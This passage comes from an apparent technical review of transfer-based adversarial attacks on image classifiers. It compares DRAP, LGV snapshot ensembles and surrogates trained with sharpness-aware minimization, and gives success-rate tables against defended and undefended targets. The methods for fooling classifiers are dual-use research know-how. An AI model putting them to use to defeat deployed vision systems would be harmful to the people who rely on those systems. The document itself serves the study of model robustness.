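DRAP, a newer attack described in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, collects snapshots in roughly this way. It starts from five networks, including a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained networks. Each continues training with its own method for 40 epochs at a constant learning rate, between 0.001 and 0.5 depending on the network. Saving the weights after every epoch gives 200 snapshots, and the attack uses each for one step.

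DRAP also searches for flat regions of the loss in input space. Before computing each gradient, it moves the image slightly towards the point where the attack works worst on the current snapshot, so the attack has to succeed from there too.

The next table gives average success against 31 ImageNet targets at 4/255. The first two attacks use the five starting networks without snapshots. SIA, the best competing attack overall, applies different random transformations to different parts of the image. "Transformers" includes some related architectures.

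| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Defended convolutional | Defended transformers | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 55.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.1% |
| SIA | 82.9% | 49.2% | 17.5% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| DRAP without the search for flatness | 77.7% | 36.3% | 24.1% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| DRAP | 80.2% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.1% |

The version in the third row is the closest to LGV. Its average is only 2.5 points below that of full DRAP and 1.5 below that of SIA, so a trajectory ensemble from varied networks remains competitive with recent methods. Adding input diversity raised its average to 50.1%, above SIA and close to the 51.2% that full DRAP reached with the same addition.

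The snapshots may not explain all of DRAP's gain over the momentum attack. The momentum attack ran for ten steps and averaged the five networks' logits, whereas DRAP ran for 200 steps with one network at a time. AdaEA, an ensemble attack that adjusts how much each network contributes, reached 21.6% on the defended convolutional targets and 19.7% on the defended transformers using only the five starting networks. Much of DRAP's advantage over momentum on defended targets may therefore come from a better way of combining networks.

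The success rates on defended targets probably also include mistakes the networks would make without an attack. Even I-FGSM scored 39.7% on one defended ResNet-50. In *RobustBlack*, where an attack succeeds only if it changes the target's prediction, no query-free attack exceeded 3% on such a network at the same limit.

The DRAP experiments do not compare against LGV. They show that snapshots from several varied networks can compete with recent attacks, but not how well LGV would do with snapshots of one ResNet-50.

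Yang and colleagues also leave LGV out of their 2025 comparison because they exclude methods that modify the surrogate. Their attack, which changes its subset of downloaded networks at each step, averaged 88.4%, compared with 79.8% for Xiong and colleagues' variance-reduction method and 73.8% for AdaEA. Neither comparison shows whether an attacker who already has several networks would gain more by downloading others or by collecting snapshots of the ones they have.

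## Starting from a model trained with sharpness-aware minimization

LGV uses ordinary SGD both to train the initial model and to collect the snapshots. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) varied the training method at both stages. When the initial model was already a good surrogate, collecting snapshots with ordinary SGD at a high learning rate made attacks less successful. This result is the most direct challenge to the idea that a wide trajectory makes a good surrogate.

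### SAM's two-step update

SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Without momentum and weight decay, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights $w$ and find the point a distance $\rho$ uphill, at $w+e$, where

$$e=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(w)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(w)\rVert}.$$

2. Compute the gradient at that point, but apply it to the original weights:

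$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(w+e).$$

In a one-dimensional valley with curvature $h$, the ordinary gradient at a distance $u$ from the bottom is $hu$, which shrinks to zero as the weight approaches the bottom. SAM instead uses $h(u+\rho)$, which shrinks only to $h\rho$. The weight therefore overshoots and eventually bounces between two points, each about $\eta h\rho/2$ from the bottom when steps are small. In a valley ten times as sharp, it bounces about ten times as far, so it settles more easily where the loss is flat.

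The second gradient doubles the computation per step, as it does in Li and colleagues' worst-case training. SAM's inventors used a radius $\rho$ of 0.05. Gubri and colleagues found that a larger radius makes a better surrogate, and they give their choice as 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, the average transfer success rate from a ResNet-50 was 56.6% after ordinary training, 77.3% after SAM with the original radius and 85.5% with the larger one.

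### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain such differences between surrogates by two properties. One is smoothness, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over images. A smaller value means a smoother surrogate. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's image gradient $g_s$ and the target's, $g_t$:

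$$S=\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

A small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss $S$ times as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient, where $S$ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The average similarity between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 was 0.141, so the attacker achieves about 14% of the largest possible increase. Training the ResNet-18 with SAM raised the average similarity to 0.196.

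The surrogate's gradient changes as the image moves further, but more slowly if the loss is smooth. The misalignment hypothesis is mainly about smoothness, because it assumes that the target's loss already resembles the surrogate's.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on transfer success. The bound depends on the similarity $S$ through $\sqrt{2-2S}$, the distance between the two gradients after scaling each to length 1. At a similarity of 0.141, this distance is 1.31, and the bound subtracts roughly 1.31 times the surrogate's own fooling rate. Because this deduction is so large, the bound is more useful for showing which changes should help than for predicting a success rate.

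They measured how strongly each property correlated with attack success across surrogates trained in many different ways, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 as the target. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the correlation was 0.91 for similarity and 0.54 for smoothness. At 16/255 the two were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. This makes sense because a larger perturbation takes the image further from the point where the gradients were compared. Together the two properties accounted for 91% of the variation in success at the smaller limit and 88% at the larger one.

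Adversarial training always made the surrogate smoother, but it also made its gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Training on very small perturbations (the "little robustness" of the paper's title) therefore produced a better surrogate than ordinary training, while training on large ones produced a worse one.

SAM was the method that best aligned a surrogate's gradients with those of networks trained in other ways, apart from methods that directly regularize the response to the image. Zhang and colleagues combined it with one of those methods, an input-Jacobian penalty, which improves smoothness more. If $F(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, the penalty adds

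$$\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_xF(x)\rVert_F$$

to the loss. The Jacobian $\nabla_xF(x)$ holds the derivative of each of the ten logits with respect to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the penalty favours networks whose logits change slowly as the picture changes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001.

### Nine trajectories on CIFAR-10

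Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with SGD, SAM, or SAM plus the penalty. They then continued training each network with each of the three methods, at a constant learning rate of 0.05, and attacked the resulting snapshots. The SAM radius was 0.1.

The table gives untargeted success rates against a ResNet-50 at 4/255. "Continued with SGD" is the ordinary LGV procedure.

| Initial model | No extra training | Continued with SGD | Continued with SAM | Continued with SAM and penalty |
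|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 76.8% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| SAM and penalty | 81.2% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 83.8% |

An initial model trained with SGD scored 79.5% when training continued with SAM. In a separate run of the same attack, an SGD-trained model with no extra training scored 54.3%.

Ordinary LGV lowered attack success by 6 points for the SAM-trained network and 7.4 points for the network with the penalty. Keeping the original training method instead raised it by 4.7 and 2.6 points. The error bars over three random seeds were 4 to 6 points for the SAM-trained start, so its figures for this one target are uncertain. But Zhang and colleagues tested four targets at two perturbation limits, with targeted and untargeted attacks, which gives 32 comparisons for the two SAM-trained starts. In all 32, continuing with SGD lowered success and keeping the original method raised it. These comparisons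 are not independent because they share the same networks, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

Targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121, also at 4/255, allow a comparison of all three starts.

| Initial model | No extra training | Continued with SGD | Continued with SAM | Continued with SAM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 36.4% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| SAM | 55.8% | 51.3% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
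| SAM and penalty | 64.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |

LGV worked as usual when it started from the SGD-trained network, adding 17 points. It lowered the results of the other two networks by more than 4 points each.

The choice of extra training mattered more than the choice of initial model. For a given initial model, changing the extra training moved the success rate by 10 to 15 points. Changing the initial model moved it by less than 5 points when the extra training used SAM, with or without the penalty. An attacker who has downloaded an ordinary network therefore has little reason to train a new one from scratch with SAM. Training the ordinary network further with SAM gave a success rate of 65.7%, about 10 points higher than a network trained with SAM throughout and attacked alone.

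### Whether a wide trajectory is enough

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM leads to a region of weight space that is good for transfer, and that SGD at a high constant rate leaves that region while lowering the training loss. In the second table, a single network trained with SAM and the penalty beats a whole LGV ensemble from an ordinary network, by 64.5% to 53.4%. They infer that a large vicinity may not determine transfer, and that the attacker needs a subspace whose geometry is tied to transfer.

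The results show that a wide trajectory is not enough. They are weaker evidence on whether width helps, because the experiment never varies it separately. All nine trajectories use the same learning rate, and the comparison between one network and an LGV ensemble changes both the training method and the number of networks. A test of width would keep the training method fixed and change the learning rate. The comparison in Gubri's thesis comes closer to this, and low-rate snapshots did badly there. The highest success rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also came from snapshots collected at a high rate.

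The inference is also fairly consistent with the LGV paper. Gubri and colleagues never attributed LGV's success to width alone, and their experiments with random noise and transplanted deviations already showed that the directions matter.

An SGD-trained network continued with SAM did about as well as a SAM-trained network continued the same way, which complicates the idea that SAM-trained networks start in a special region. Either SAM can quickly move the weights from an ordinary region to a good one, or the starting region doesn't matter much.

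The stability limit on curvature suggests another explanation. An ordinary network starts above the limit, so high-rate SGD makes it flatter. A SAM-trained network may start well below the limit. SGD would then do little to keep it that flat, and it could drift towards sharper weights. SAM, by contrast, continues to steer the network towards flat regions throughout the extra training. Measuring the curvature of the snapshots from each start would test this explanation.

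It is also unclear how much of the gain from continued SAM comes from using many snapshots and how much from the extra training. Attacks on single snapshots, or on their average, would separate the two. Zhang and colleagues speculate that attacking one SAM-trained network is somewhat like attacking an ensemble, since SAM trains a single network to represent its neighbours. If so, a SAM-trained network should gain less from extra snapshots than an ordinary network. In the targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, the SAM-trained network gained 7.6 points from continued SAM, while the ordinary network gained 17 from continued SGD.

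### LGV from a SAM-trained network on ImageNet

Gubri and colleagues tried a similar combination on ImageNet and reached a more favourable conclusion. They applied ordinary LGV, which uses SGD to collect the snapshots, to their SGD-trained ResNet-50 and to the one trained with large-radius SAM. The table gives average success against ten targets. The figures for single networks at 2/255 and 8/255 are calculated from the published rates for each target.

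| Perturbation limit | SGD network alone | LGV from SGD network | SAM network alone | LGV from SAM network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.3% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 4/255 | 17.8% | 53.5% | 48.7% | 54.7% |
| 8/255 | 35.4% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 73.7% |

LGV from the SAM-trained network had the highest average at 4/255 and 8/255. Gubri and colleagues take this as evidence that the two methods complement each other, because SAM produces a single network with more generic features and LGV adds variety.

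The evidence that LGV and SAM improve separate aspects of the surrogate is weak. Starting from the SAM-trained network improved LGV by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. At 4/255, eight other techniques tested on the same two networks each gained at least 22 points from the change. Momentum, for example, went from 26.8% to 59.6%, higher than LGV from either start. If LGV and SAM improved separate aspects, LGV should have gained much more too.

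More likely, the difference is small because high-rate SGD undoes most of the effect of SAM training. Djilani and colleagues similarly found that LGV's extra training removed the robustness of an adversarially trained surrogate. Some effect of the starting network remains, since the two LGV ensembles did better on different targets. At 4/255, starting from the SAM-trained network lowered success on the ResNet-50 target from 93.3% to 88.7%, but raised it on VGG19 from 64.4% to 70.3% and on Inception v1 from 49.3% to 56.8%. The SAM start therefore seems to help most when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's.

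The two papers appear to disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Gubri and colleagues compare LGV started from a SAM-trained network with LGV started from an ordinary one. On that comparison, the papers roughly agree that the starting network makes little difference. In Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, the success rate was 51.3% starting from the SAM-trained network and 53.4% starting from the ordinary one. Adding the Jacobian penalty to the initial training did leave a lasting advantage, with a success rate of 60.2%.

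Zhang and colleagues instead compare LGV from a SAM-trained network with the same network before the extra training. At 4/255, the extra SGD training lowered attack success on all four CIFAR-10 targets, but on ImageNet it raised success on nine of ten targets and increased the average by 6 points.

At 2/255, however, the ImageNet results look more like those on CIFAR-10. The average success rate did not change, but success fell on Swin-S, a vision transformer, and on all four ResNet-type targets, including a drop of nearly 7 points on WideResNet-50. It rose on the other five targets. This fits the idea that the extra training helps by adding variety among the networks but also undoes some of the benefit of SAM. Which effect is larger could depend on the target, the perturbation limit and the data. The experiments also differ in architecture and SAM radius, so the cause is unclear from these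 results.

Gubri and colleagues warn that switching to SGD after training a network with SAM might create a conflict, and suggest adapting the collection of snapshots to SAM. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by continuing with SAM, which removed the loss. Repeating those runs on ImageNet would show whether combining SAM and LGV can gain more than the one or two points found so far.
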